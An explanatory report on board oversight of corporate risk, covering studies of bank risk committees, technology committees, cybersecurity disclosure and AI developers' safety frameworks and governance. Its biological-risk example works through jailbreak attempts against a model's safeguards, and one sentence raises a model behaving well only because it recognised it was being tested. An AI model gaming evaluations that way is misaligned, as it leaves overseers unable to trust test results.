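Ittner and Keusch found a similar pattern in the risk of the companies' shares, which they measured by the volatility of returns and by "tail risk", the risk of unusually large losses. Companies with more mature risk management had lower risk on both measures. Board involvement had no detectable direct effect on either, but it had an indirect effect through maturity.

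Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that involvement and maturity each have a score from 1 to 5, and that:

- giving responsibility to both the board and a committee, instead of a committee alone, raises involvement by 0.6 points;
- each extra point of involvement raises maturity by 0.5 points;
- each extra point of maturity lowers the annual volatility of the company's shares by 4 percentage points, for example from 30% to 26%.

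One extra point of involvement then lowers volatility by 0.5 × 4 = 2 percentage points. Assigning responsibility to both bodies lowers it by 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 percentage points. Researchers look for a direct effect by comparing companies with equally mature systems but different levels of board involvement. If those companies have the same volatility on average, the direct effect is zero and the whole 2-point reduction comes through maturity.

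A successful review of a specific risk might well have a direct effect, meaning that it reduces the risk without improving the company's procedures. For example, directors who learn that a model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon could reduce the risk immediately by stopping its release. Ittner and Keusch found no evidence of a direct effect, so their results give more support to boards that improve the risk management system than to boards that intervene in particular decisions.

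But the study would probably not detect the effect of an intervention like this one, because boards rarely make such decisions and the effect could easily be lost in an average across 297 companies. Share prices also reflect harm to outsiders only to the extent that investors expect the company to pay for it. Stopping the release of a model with a small chance of causing thousands of deaths might even lower the share price if investors did not know about the risk or did not expect the company to be liable.

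Ittner also told Knowledge at Wharton that boards and senior managers had surprisingly informal discussions of risk appetite, and that limiting discussion of risk practices to annual or quarterly board meetings was "very detrimental". Companies that included risk responsibilities in board evaluations had better practices. These findings suggest that boards need both formal duties and frequent contact with managers, though courts and researchers may find little record of informal contact in the minutes.

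### Why the correlations do not settle cause

Ittner and Keusch interpret their results as showing that involved boards improve risk management systems. The effect could also run the other way, because a good system may produce clear reports that get directors more involved. Either effect would create a correlation between board involvement and the system's maturity, and both could be happening at once. Only the second would support the idea that adopting a formal system leads directors to examine risks.

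A third factor, such as regulation, could also lead companies to have both mature risk systems and involved boards. In a hypothetical group of 100 strictly regulated companies, 80% have mature systems and 80% have involved boards, with no connection between the two. In another group of 100 lightly regulated companies, both figures are 20%, again with no connection. If researchers combined the groups, they would find involved boards at 68% of the companies with mature systems and 32% of the rest. A formal system would appear to more than double the chance of having an involved board, even though it had no effect on the board.

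Researchers can measure regulation and adjust for it. It is much harder to adjust for a chief executive who welcomes difficult questions, and who might both build a good system and encourage directors to examine particular dangers. If that chief executive left, the system might remain while directors stopped examining those dangers.

Surveys could also inflate the link between board involvement and the maturity of the risk system when the same person describes both. Someone who is proud of the company's risk management may give both high scores. This is less of a problem for Ittner and Keusch's findings about share prices, because those prices came from the market.

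Stronger evidence could come from a rule that required some companies to adopt a formal system and exempted similar companies. Researchers could then compare how the two groups of boards changed. This comparison would still have a weakness, because companies forced to adopt a system may be the most likely to do it for show.

### When boards attend to some risks more than others

A single score for board oversight can also hide differences in how companies handle each risk. *Board risk oversight and environmental and social performance* (Amiraslani et al., 2025) studied an international sample of companies. Those with more extensive board risk oversight were more likely to link pay to environmental and social results, adopt policies on these risks and publish a report about them. They were also more likely to set environmental targets, but no more likely to set social ones.

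More board risk oversight was associated with lower environmental costs, measured in money, but also with lower employee benefits and a higher likelihood of social risk incidents. Amiraslani and colleagues interpret this as boards prioritising some risks over others because their capacity for oversight is limited.

That interpretation is sensible, but there are others. Companies that had already suffered social incidents may have responded by increasing board oversight. Or the policies and reports may have been substantive for environmental risks and mostly symbolic for social ones, in which case each theory would be right about part of the same company. The paper describes its evidence on outcomes as exploratory.

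If boards do prioritise in this way, an AI developer's board could score well on oversight while neglecting one of the worst dangers. Directors might spend most of their time on cyberattacks, which are frequent and prompt customer complaints, and very little on loss of control. Someone would have to ask about each danger separately to find this out.

### What disclosures and minutes can reveal

Most outsiders must rely on what a company discloses about its board. Since 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, has required public companies to describe the board's role in risk oversight in their annual proxy statements to shareholders. The SEC does not prescribe the content, so a company can write several paragraphs without revealing much.

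*Are required SEC proxy disclosures about the board's role in risk oversight substantive?* (Beasley, Branson and colleagues, 2020) checked these descriptions against private scores from the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's. The agency's analysts rate a company's management and governance partly from visits and internal documents, which can include board minutes and reports on top risks. The researchers chose 81 American companies with each of three scores, "strong", "satisfactory" and "fair", and counted how many of 11 risk oversight practices each company mentioned.

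Strong companies mentioned 4.6 of the practices on average, compared with 3.5 for satisfactory companies and 3.6 for fair ones. After adjusting for size and financial risk, the researchers found that mentioning more practices was associated with a higher score, but writing more words was not. Each extra practice was associated with about 38% higher odds of a strong score rather than a satisfactory one. Strong and fair companies did not differ significantly in the main sample, but the fair companies were generally smaller, which may have hidden a difference. A difference did appear among 33 companies of more similar size.

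A specific disclosure is therefore somewhat more informative than a long one, but in this study "specific" means specific about the process. The 11 practices include delegating oversight to a committee, making managers responsible for particular risks and receiving an annual report on top risks. They do not include directors examining a named risk.

Minutes are better evidence because they record what directors discussed. In *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach analysed the board minutes of 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a substantial stake. On about two-thirds of the issues, directors were monitoring managers rather than making business decisions themselves. Managers almost always presented a single option, and boards rarely disagreed with the chief executive. On about 8% of issues, directors asked for more information or an update.

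These boards mostly responded to what managers presented, although they were not passive. The sample of eleven partly state-owned companies is small and unusual, and minutes can omit informal conversations or soften disagreements. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach also did not test whether a formal risk management system changed what the boards discussed.

None of these studies directly tests whether adopting a formal risk system leads directors to examine specific risks. A direct test would compare minutes and board papers from before and after adoption with those of similar companies that had not adopted a system. Researchers would need to record whether directors discussed a particular danger, saw the evidence, heard from people who disagreed and made a decision. Companies seldom release these documents unless a court or regulator makes them, which helps explain why so much of the research relies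 on surveys. Because only a few companies train frontier models, even a good study of other companies would leave considerable doubt about any particular developer's board.

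## Board committees and directors' expertise in overseeing technology risk

A board committee can spend far more time on one subject than the full board can. If a ten-member board gives AI safety 30 minutes of a six-hour meeting, three of its directors could meet a week earlier for two hours and question the head of biological testing thoroughly. The board can choose those three for their expertise. With a committee in place, managers also know whom to call when a test goes wrong, and if nobody reviewed the results, it is clear who should have.

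Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* that the value of a risk committee depends on how hard the company's risks are to measure. At a bank that mainly lends to households and small firms, directors can get most of the information they need from the ordinary accounts, which the audit committee already checks. But a bank that trades derivatives relies on estimates of future losses, for which there are no standard rules, so someone on the board has to find out whether those estimates are reliable and complete. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities also lack settled rules, so by this argument a frontier developer should benefit from a risk committee more than most banks do.

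The main drawback of a committee is that the other directors may stop examining the issues it handles. Committee members can also form a clique and keep information from the rest of the board, and Stulz and colleagues cite earlier research in which giving committees formal authority impaired both communication among directors and company performance. For example, a committee might tell the other seven directors only that a model "passed its biology evaluation". A director who once ran a laboratory might have asked why the test was a written examination if she had seen it.

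### Bank risk committees after the Dodd–Frank Act

Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis. It required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. Some banks already had these and others did not, so researchers could study what happens when a law forces a board to set up a committee.

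Lakshmi Balasubramanyan and three other economists describe their study of banks covered by the Dodd-Frank Act in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). They used a difference-in-differences method, which compared the change in risk at banks that did not yet comply when the law passed with the change at banks that already did. For each bank in the first group, they left out the years between the law's passage and the bank's compliance.

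Suppose, with invented numbers, that the annual volatility of share prices fell from 40% to 30% at the banks that had to set up a committee, and from 38% to 28% at the banks that already had one. The estimated effect of the new committees is zero, because volatility fell by ten percentage points in both groups. Someone who looked only at the first group would credit the committees with a large improvement.

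The economists also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it that had no committee, limiting the sample to banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets. Banks of similar size should be alike in most other ways, though several other Dodd–Frank rules also started at $10 billion.

The economists ran 120 versions of the analysis on data from 2005 to 2018, using five measures of risk that included volatility, tail risk and bad loans. The committee or risk officer was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the versions, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant difference in 83%. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a rule with no effect would produce about 2.5% in each direction by chance, which is roughly the share of favourable results they found. The unfavourable results are harder to attribute to chance, but the versions overlap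 too much to count as 120 separate tests. The economists concluded that the mandate had no significant causal effect on risk.

An earlier version of the study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), found strong evidence that bank risk fell after the Act, but no evidence near the size thresholds that committees or risk officers caused the decline. Drexel LeBow's *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* reports that banks also paid more attention to risk, but that this too was unrelated to the mandates. The data therefore do not support crediting a bank's new committee for its lower risk.

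Stulz and colleagues separated large banks that set up a committee before 2010, which they treat as voluntary, from those that did so in 2010 or later, which they treat as forced. They measured expertise by the share of committee members who had served on a risk committee elsewhere, had been a finance chief or treasurer at another company, or held an MBA or a master's degree in finance. (They did not count members who also sat on the audit committee.) Their main results, for 2003 to 2018, were:

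| | Committee set up before 2010 | Committee set up in 2010 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Having a committee | Lower tail risk, but higher volatility and lower returns to shareholders | No significant change in risk or performance |
| More expertise on the committee | Fewer nonperforming loans and a better return for the risk taken | Higher loan losses and higher accounting profits |

At banks that adopted a committee voluntarily, having experts as half the members rather than none was associated with nonperforming loans that were lower by 0.25% of assets. This is a large difference, since the average at banks with committees in 2006 was 0.5%. But cautious management could explain both the better loans and these banks' decisions to have a committee and put experts on it.

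The division into voluntary and forced adopters is also rough. By 2018, 54% of the smaller banks in the sample had a risk committee even though the mandate did not apply to them, so some of the large banks that adopted one after 2010 would presumably have done so anyway.

Directors who trust a bank's risk estimates may reasonably let it take more risk, so Stulz and colleagues do not think lower risk is the right test of a committee. They also looked at the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above a risk-free investment by the volatility of returns. A share that returns 10% when safe bonds return 2%, with volatility of 20%, has a Sharpe ratio of (10 − 2) / 20 = 0.4. A good safety committee at an AI developer might likewise approve more releases because it trusts the tests. But the Sharpe ratio, like other measures based on share prices, largely leaves out harm to outsiders.

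The financial crisis is another test, since risk committees should matter most when things go badly. Of the 61 large banks in the sample, 24 had a risk committee in 2006. In 2007 and 2008, those banks had no lower risk and no better share returns than the others, after adjusting for differences such as size and capital. The regressions had only 77 observations, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

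One of the researchers interviewed 19 committee chairs in 2017, 14 of them at banks, to find out what the committees do. All 18 who answered a question about their main contact named the chief risk officer, and none described a chief executive obstructing that contact. Stulz and colleagues conclude that these committees do not simply approve what managers propose. That seems right about how they gather information, but the chairs were describing their own work. Their ratings of how often their committee disagreed with management on risk policy also averaged only 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5.

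The chairs also said that regulatory matters, such as preparing for inspections and responding to the findings, took up 54% of meeting time on average. The researchers used two AI models to classify the bank transcripts and got different results on whether the committees had enough time for new or developing issues. One model classified 38% of the clear answers as yes, and the other 75%. At least some committees seem to have little time left for risks that regulators haven't yet asked about.

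### Technology committees and data breaches

Cybersecurity is closer to AI safety than bank lending is, because directors have to oversee technical work that few of them could do. Some boards have a technology committee, but it may not oversee risk. *What is the role of the board‐level technology committee?* reports that about 10% of public companies have one. Of the 50 charters it examined, fewer than half covered operational risks such as data breaches. Most of the committees focused on strategy, such as which technologies the company should develop. An AI developer's technology committee could therefore spend all its time on making models more capable.

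Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, in *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies, from 2005 to 2013. Those with a technology committee were more likely to report a data breach. The researchers interpret this as better detection, and it is easy to see how that could happen. Suppose there are 1,000 companies without a committee and 1,000 with one:

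- Attackers breach 40 of the companies without a committee. Half of these notice, so 20 report a breach.
- Attackers breach only 30 of the companies with a committee. But 80% of these notice, so 24 report a breach.

In this invented case, the committees prevented a quarter of breaches, but a researcher counting breach reports would find 20% more at the companies with committees.

The same difficulty affects a more favourable finding in the paper. Companies whose chief financial officer had IT expertise were less likely to report breaches, which Haislip and colleagues interpret as a sign of better prevention. They may be right, but if more reports mean better detection in the other case, the counts alone cannot confirm either explanation.

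Companies may also create committees in response to a breach. According to the American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance*, companies that have had a breach are more likely to add IT responsibilities to their audit committee's charter. If the same weaknesses lead to another breach a year later, the new responsibilities will be associated with more breaches even if they helped a little.

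Investors seem to value technology committees. Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches*, found that share prices fell less after an external breach if the company had a technology committee. Shareholders may expect such a company to recover faster, or may simply find the committee reassuring. Some of that reassurance is probably misplaced, since many of the committees' charters don't mention breaches.

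### Directors' technical expertise

The evidence for expertise is somewhat better than the evidence for committees. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, a conference paper on American public companies from 2010 to 2021, reports that companies with a larger share of directors with IT degrees had fewer breaches, and lost fewer records and less money when breaches did occur. The link was clearest for attacks that exploit human mistakes, such as falling for phishing (tricking employees into revealing passwords) or configuring systems wrongly.

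These directors did not push for more spending on IT, although their apparent benefit was larger where spending was sufficient. Their companies' annual reports gave more attention to cybersecurity, which the paper treats as a sign of a stronger security culture. It is plausible that directors help in this way, because a director who meets managers every few weeks can ask why half the staff skipped their security training but is unlikely to find a flaw in the firewall.

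Companies tended to add IT-trained directors after a cyberattack, and then had fewer breaches. The new directors may have helped, but a company that has just had a serious breach usually also replaces software, hires security staff and retrains employees, and any of these could explain the improvement.

The paper uses state laws that made companies disclose data breaches to try to isolate the directors' effect. The idea is that these laws changed the local supply of directors with IT expertise for reasons unrelated to any one company's security. This works only if the laws affected breaches in no other way, which is doubtful. A disclosure law can change how many breaches companies report and give them a reason to improve their security, whoever sits on the board.

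Vincent, Higgs and Pinsker surveyed senior IT professionals about the maturity of their company's IT risk management instead of counting breaches. Maturity was higher where the board had more expertise and was more involved, and lower where a committee of managers, rather than directors, oversaw the risk. It did not differ by whether the full board, the audit committee, a risk committee or a technology committee was responsible for oversight. Ittner and Keusch similarly found that dedicated risk committees made no detectable difference.

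Having some directors who take responsibility for the risk and know enough to be useful therefore seems to matter much more than which committee they sit on. But the same people rated both the board and the processes, and mature processes do not guarantee fewer breaches. An IT degree is also a poor guide to whether someone can judge AI safety evidence. A director who studied databases in 1995 may be no better than a lawyer at judging whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

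### Cybersecurity disclosure since 2018

Formal oversight of cybersecurity has spread quickly among the largest American companies. EY's *Cybersecurity disclosures* tracks what Fortune 100 companies say in their annual filings, with 79 companies in the 2024 count:

| What the company disclosed | 2018 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one board committee oversees cybersecurity | 76% | 89% | 95% |
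| The audit committee oversees it | 61% | 72% | 81% |
| A technology committee oversees it | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| At least one director's biography mentions cybersecurity | 34% | 56% | 71% |
| The chief information security officer informs the board | 9% | 28% | 70% |
| The company runs simulations or similar exercises | 3% | 9% | 47% |

Most companies gave cybersecurity to an existing committee, usually the audit committee, which must also oversee the accounts. Reporting by security chiefs grew much faster than the number of committees, and may be the more useful change, because it lets directors question the person who knows where the defences are weak.

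Some of the increase after 2022 reflects SEC rules adopted in July 2023, which require companies to describe how they manage cyber risks and how the board oversees them. The rules first applied to annual reports for financial years that ended on or after 15 December 2023. EY points out that a company may do something without disclosing it, so a company that had run simulations for years may have first mentioned them in 2024.

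It is not clear that security improved as these structures spread. EY cites FBI figures in which losses from reported cybercrime rose 22% in a year to $12.5 billion. But that total covers the whole country, including individuals who fell for investment scams, so it is weak evidence about the boards of 79 very large companies. Attackers also improved over the same period, and losses might have been higher without the committees. Measuring the effect would require breach rates at these companies before and after each change, adjusted for how well each company detected breaches, and EY's count does not include these data.

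The SEC had also proposed requiring companies to disclose whether any director had cybersecurity expertise and to describe that expertise, but it dropped this from the final rules after many comments. IR Magazine's *SEC adopts cyber-security rules without director expertise element* quotes its main reason, that companies design and run effective security processes "largely at the management level". The SEC added that directors with broad skills in risk management and strategy often oversee such work well without specialist knowledge, as they do with other technical subjects. According to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity*, it also thought investors could make sound decisions from the other disclosures.

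The SEC was deciding what investors need to know, not how to make companies secure. Its final rule, *Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* (Federal Register, 2023), describes the requirements as "indifferent as to whether and to what degree" a company has chosen to manage a cyber risk. The SEC's decision is therefore weak evidence that expertise does not matter. The argument about general skills is also more convincing for cybersecurity than for loss of control, because directors overseeing cybersecurity can draw on established standards and a large industry of outside testers, whereas experts disagree about what tests for loss of control mean.

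Still, there were good practical reasons to oppose the proposal. A company could have met it by appointing one former security executive, and the other directors might then have deferred to that person. EY's count of director biographies also shows that most large companies now report such expertise anyway, though a line in a biography may describe a career in security or only a short course.

### How Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and xAI divide the work

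Boards differ in how they assign oversight of AI. Nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have given it to a specific committee, such as the audit or governance committee, according to Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026). In Britain's FTSE 100, the law firm Freshfields reports that 19% of boards delegate it to the audit or risk committee, 16% have a dedicated AI committee and 7% keep it with the full board. The others use a general committee or leave responsibility undefined. Nearly all these companies buy AI rather than develop frontier models, so their committees mostly deal with questions such as data protection and which tools employees may use.

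Some directors oppose delegating AI oversight to a committee. In *The 2026 AI Board Playbook*, Nina Richardson, who sits on four boards, tells Pellet that AI is changing too fast to leave to one committee. Her boards usually discuss it at every meeting and examine it in depth every other quarter. This keeps all the directors involved, but ten people with a full agenda may never get to the test results.

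At Microsoft, the board's environmental, social and public policy committee oversees responsible AI, while its audit committee oversees cybersecurity. A model that can find and exploit software weaknesses concerns both committees, and each could reasonably assume that the other was examining it. Assigning cybersecurity to a committee did not prevent serious failures. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, an American government panel, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a 2023 intrusion into its email service. The panel called the company's security culture inadequate and urged its chief executive and directors to focus on it directly.

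Alphabet's audit and compliance committee long oversaw risk. In 2024 Trillium, an asset manager, proposed explicitly including AI in the committee's charter. Alphabet's board opposed the proposal and it failed, as was likely because the company's two founders hold a majority of the votes. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance as part of settling a shareholder lawsuit about competition law. Directors on such a committee don't have to divide its meetings between risk and the company's accounts. But because the committee came out of a dispute about competition law, it could easily spend most of its time on legal compliance, as many bank risk committees do.

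Meta's board has an audit and risk oversight committee for risk in general and a privacy committee that also covers product compliance. Independent directors run these committees, but Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can decide who sits on the board.

Much less is public about xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer. It began in 2023 as a private company in Nevada, without the disclosure duties of a listed company. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) includes Musk's conflicts of interest among the problems with xAI's governance. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, acquired xAI in February 2026, so the directors with final authority over xAI's models now also oversee rockets and satellites. A board with that range of work would need a specialist committee more than a board that oversees only AI.

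### Meta's privacy committee as a test

Meta's privacy committee is unusual because a regulator required it and specified many of its powers. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, accused Meta, then called Facebook, of breaking an earlier order on user privacy. The company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order, which took effect in 2020.

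The order addressed several weaknesses a committee can have. An independent nominating committee chooses the privacy committee's members, who must also be independent, and only a supermajority can remove them. The privacy committee approves the appointment of the company's privacy compliance officers, and only the committee can remove them. An outside assessor reviews the privacy programme, may not rely mainly on what managers say, and reports to the committee every quarter. Zuckerberg must personally certify that the company is complying. Few of the banks' committees would have had nearly this much independence from the chief executive.

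In 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had not fully complied, and proposed tighter restrictions. Meta disputed the allegations. Two of them, about a children's messaging app and outside developers' access to users' data, mostly concern conduct from before the committee existed, so they are a poor test of the committee. The assessor's findings are more relevant. The FTC said the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and that these posed substantial risks to the public.

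The programme still had serious gaps after the committee began work, but nobody knows how large they would have been without it. The case covers one company with no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the committee reduced harm. It does suggest that the assessor's independent access to evidence was at least as important as the committee's existence. An assessor who answered only to managers might never have reported the gaps so plainly, and the committee could hardly have corrected gaps that nobody had found.

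### A mandatory AI safety committee

Jennifer Fan and Xuan-Thao Nguyen, two American law professors, want state corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board committee on AI safety. They argue that the unusual structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have not removed ordinary conflicts within boards. They cite the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 as evidence that its structure was not working.

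Under Fan and Nguyen's proposal, the committee would have three independent directors, all experts in AI safety from universities, AI laboratories or elsewhere in the private sector. The National Venture Capital Association, which represents start-up investors, might publish a list of candidates. Inside and outside experts would help the committee keep up with AI's risks and benefits. The committee would also recommend a compliance framework to the board and require periodic audits. Fan and Nguyen accept that this would cost start-ups money but think the danger justifies it.

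The proposal compares the committee to the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies, and describes SEC regulations as requiring all three. The regulation it cites requires companies to state whether they have such committees, while the requirement to have them comes mainly from the stock exchanges' listing rules. This error does not defeat the proposal, but it means that the closest precedent for a legislature forcing companies to set up a specialist risk committee is the Dodd–Frank Act, and the results there were disappointing.

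Fan and Nguyen could fairly reply that many banks had no committee because they did not need one, since their risks were simple or their directors already understood them. A frontier developer's risks are severe and hard to measure, and Stulz and colleagues expect a committee to be most useful for such risks. Banks also had government inspectors before the Act and more of them afterwards, so an extra committee may have added little. A committee might add more at AI developers, which have much less outside supervision.

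The requirement for expertise is the best part of the proposal because expertise is the feature most consistently linked to better results, both in the cybersecurity studies and at the banks that set up committees voluntarily. But at the banks that adopted committees after the Act, more expertise was associated with higher loan losses. Requiring qualified members by law cannot make a board that did not want the committee listen to them.

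Finding those members would also be difficult. Few people can judge evidence about weapons uplift or loss of control, and many of them work for a developer, own shares in one or have close ties to someone who does. Fan and Nguyen's history of OpenAI's board includes two examples. Holden Karnofsky left in 2021 because his wife was helping to start Anthropic, and Reid Hoffman left in 2023 to avoid conflicts with his investments. If the law excluded everyone with such ties, the committee might have to rely on academics who have never seen a developer's internal tests.

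The larger weakness is that the committee would have little power. It could recommend a framework and demand audits, but the proposal doesn't give it the power to delay or block a release, which OpenAI's committee has. The proposal also doesn't change who elects the directors. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital investors often control a start-up's board, and those investors could replace a committee member who became inconvenient. The FTC thought this problem serious enough at Facebook to regulate how members join and leave the privacy committee.

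A change to one state's corporate law would also be fairly easy to avoid. If Delaware required the committee and Nevada did not, a developer could reincorporate in Nevada. Because the proposal covers only start-ups, it would not apply to Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta.

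## What AI developers' safety frameworks assign to the board

A safety framework is a formal risk management system for the catastrophic risks of AI models. The developer names the dangers it will test for, sets the capability level at which each becomes serious, and lists the safeguards a model needs once it reaches that level. Most of the text describes the work of staff and managers, and directors usually appear only in a short passage on governance, if at all.

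At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, a group of developers promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of the 12 that had done so by the time of the study. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management. They took their criteria from a risk management model (Campos and colleagues, 2025) that adapts practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking.

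In the Campos model, a company starts with a risk tolerance. It then chooses a key risk indicator, which measures how dangerous the AI model is, and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. If the AI model reaches a set score on the risk indicator, the safeguards must reach a set score on the control indicator. If they can't, the company should pause development or release until they can.

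### A model that fails its safeguard test

Suppose a developer has adopted the tolerance from the earlier biological example: no more than one chance in 100,000 a year that its model contributes decisively to an attack that kills a thousand people. (The numbers that follow are also invented.)

Staff estimate that each year 20 people with basic technical training will seriously try to make a weapon with the model. If the model helped them fully, each would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding. Without safeguards, the yearly risk is about 20 × 1/2,000 = 1/100, which is 1,000 times the tolerance. The safeguards therefore have to keep at least 999 in every 1,000 of these people from getting the help they need.

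Under the framework, a model is dangerous if it raises the share of novices who complete a harmless stand-in task by 20 percentage points. In the test, 10% of novices succeed with a search engine and textbooks, and 34% succeed with the model. The difference is 24 points, so the model has crossed the capability threshold and needs the stronger set of safeguards.

Under the framework's standard for those safeguards, no more than one in 1,000 attempts to trick the model may succeed. Testers make 5,000 attempts and 20 succeed, which is one in 250, or four times the maximum.

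Who decides what to do next depends on the company. OpenAI describes its procedures in its *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements. Anthropic's rules are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July. Besides managers, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) also have a role. The LTBT's trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors.

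| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold and the safeguard standard | Managers and senior staff propose changes, and the legal team runs the process. The SSC sees material changes. | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the LTBT. |
| Judging whether the model has crossed the threshold | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several teams, reviews the evidence and advises top management. The SSC can require a report. | Staff experts write the assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate. The board need not see it yet. |
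| Responding to the failed safeguard test | Top management accepts or rejects the group's recommendation. The SSC can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. | The same two executives decide. The board and the LTBT then receive the decision, the risk report and staff feedback on it. |

At both companies, managers normally decide before the directors act. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, also approves decisions about models. The officer would therefore have to judge whether the company had followed its policy in decisions he or she had approved.

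In the example, managers would probably hold the model back and ask engineers to improve the filter. Suppose the testers then make another 5,000 attempts and five succeed. The safeguards now meet the standard of one in 1,000, so managers release the model and the directors read that it passed.

But the standard applies to each attempt, while the tolerance depends on whether a person ever gets through. Someone who tries 100 times has a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, of getting through at least once. The yearly risk is then about 1/100 × 9.5%, or one in 1,050, which is roughly 95 times the tolerance. This assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of success and that the company doesn't ban the user first. Bans would reduce the risk, and a published trick that anyone could copy would increase it.

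A director who knew no biology would still find this problem by asking how many times one person could try, and not only whether the model had met the standard.

Developers' frameworks rarely contain numerical limits that a board could check managers' decisions against. OpenAI defines severe harm as including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from one incident, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets no maximum acceptable probability of such harm. The framework's middle tier for biological and chemical risk covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and the final judgment about whether a model has reached a tier is "holistic". Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Both approaches leave room for evidence that doesn't fit a formula,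 which is sensible when the tests are so new, but they also make it hard for a director to show that managers have accepted too much risk.

### How 12 frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues graded each framework against 65 weighted criteria, on a scale from 0% (no mention) to 100%. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Anthropic scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing and evaluating them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance. Its overall score of 34% was the highest of the 12. OpenAI came next with 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, was lowest with 8%.

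The researchers also calculated that a company copying the best-scoring company's practices on each criterion would score 54% overall.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best practices combined | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance has the widest gap because companies can borrow board committees, risk officers and audits from older industries, while nobody yet has good methods for much of the analysis. If so, most developers could improve their governance fairly quickly. But SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati AI company, and that framework had the highest scores for a management risk committee and for external audit. The researchers disclose this, but the combined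 figure for governance still partly reflects their own advice to a company that doesn't train leading models.

The scores for the six developers compared in this reference show how differently they describe their oversight:

| | All governance criteria | Board-level risk committee | Executive risk officer | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
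| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 25% | 50% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |

Anthropic and OpenAI have almost opposite strengths. OpenAI scored well because its framework lets a board committee review decisions and demand reports, and lets the board "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action" where necessary. But OpenAI had no executive risk officer, and its framework did not mention internal audit. Anthropic had such an officer, though Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether that person made decisions or challenged them. Anthropic's full board received reports, but its policy did not assign those reports to a risk committee.

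Only three of the 12 companies scored above 10% for a board-level committee. One of them was Naver, a South Korean internet company. Eight companies scored zero for an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. By contrast, ten scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to proceed with a model. Developers had therefore written much more about how managers make decisions than about who can overrule them.

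These grades cover only written commitments, and companies' conduct may be better or worse. Microsoft's board has a committee that oversees responsible AI and Meta's has one that oversees risk, yet both companies scored 10% or less because their frameworks barely mentioned the board. A company can also write a good framework and ignore it. The researchers cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a published summary of a model's testing and limits) despite committing to share its test results.

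The grades also don't measure whether a process works well. The developer in the biological example could have scored highly because it had a numerical tolerance, a capability threshold and a safeguard standard. An assessor who checked only that the standard existed would not have noticed that it counted the wrong thing. Similarly, OpenAI scored 90% for letting a committee review decisions and the board reverse them, whether or not either ever does.

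### What changed in 2026

Stelling and colleagues graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, under which the board approved changes to the policy and both the board and the LTBT received reports on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate, arguing that a pause by one careful developer might leave AI development to less careful ones.

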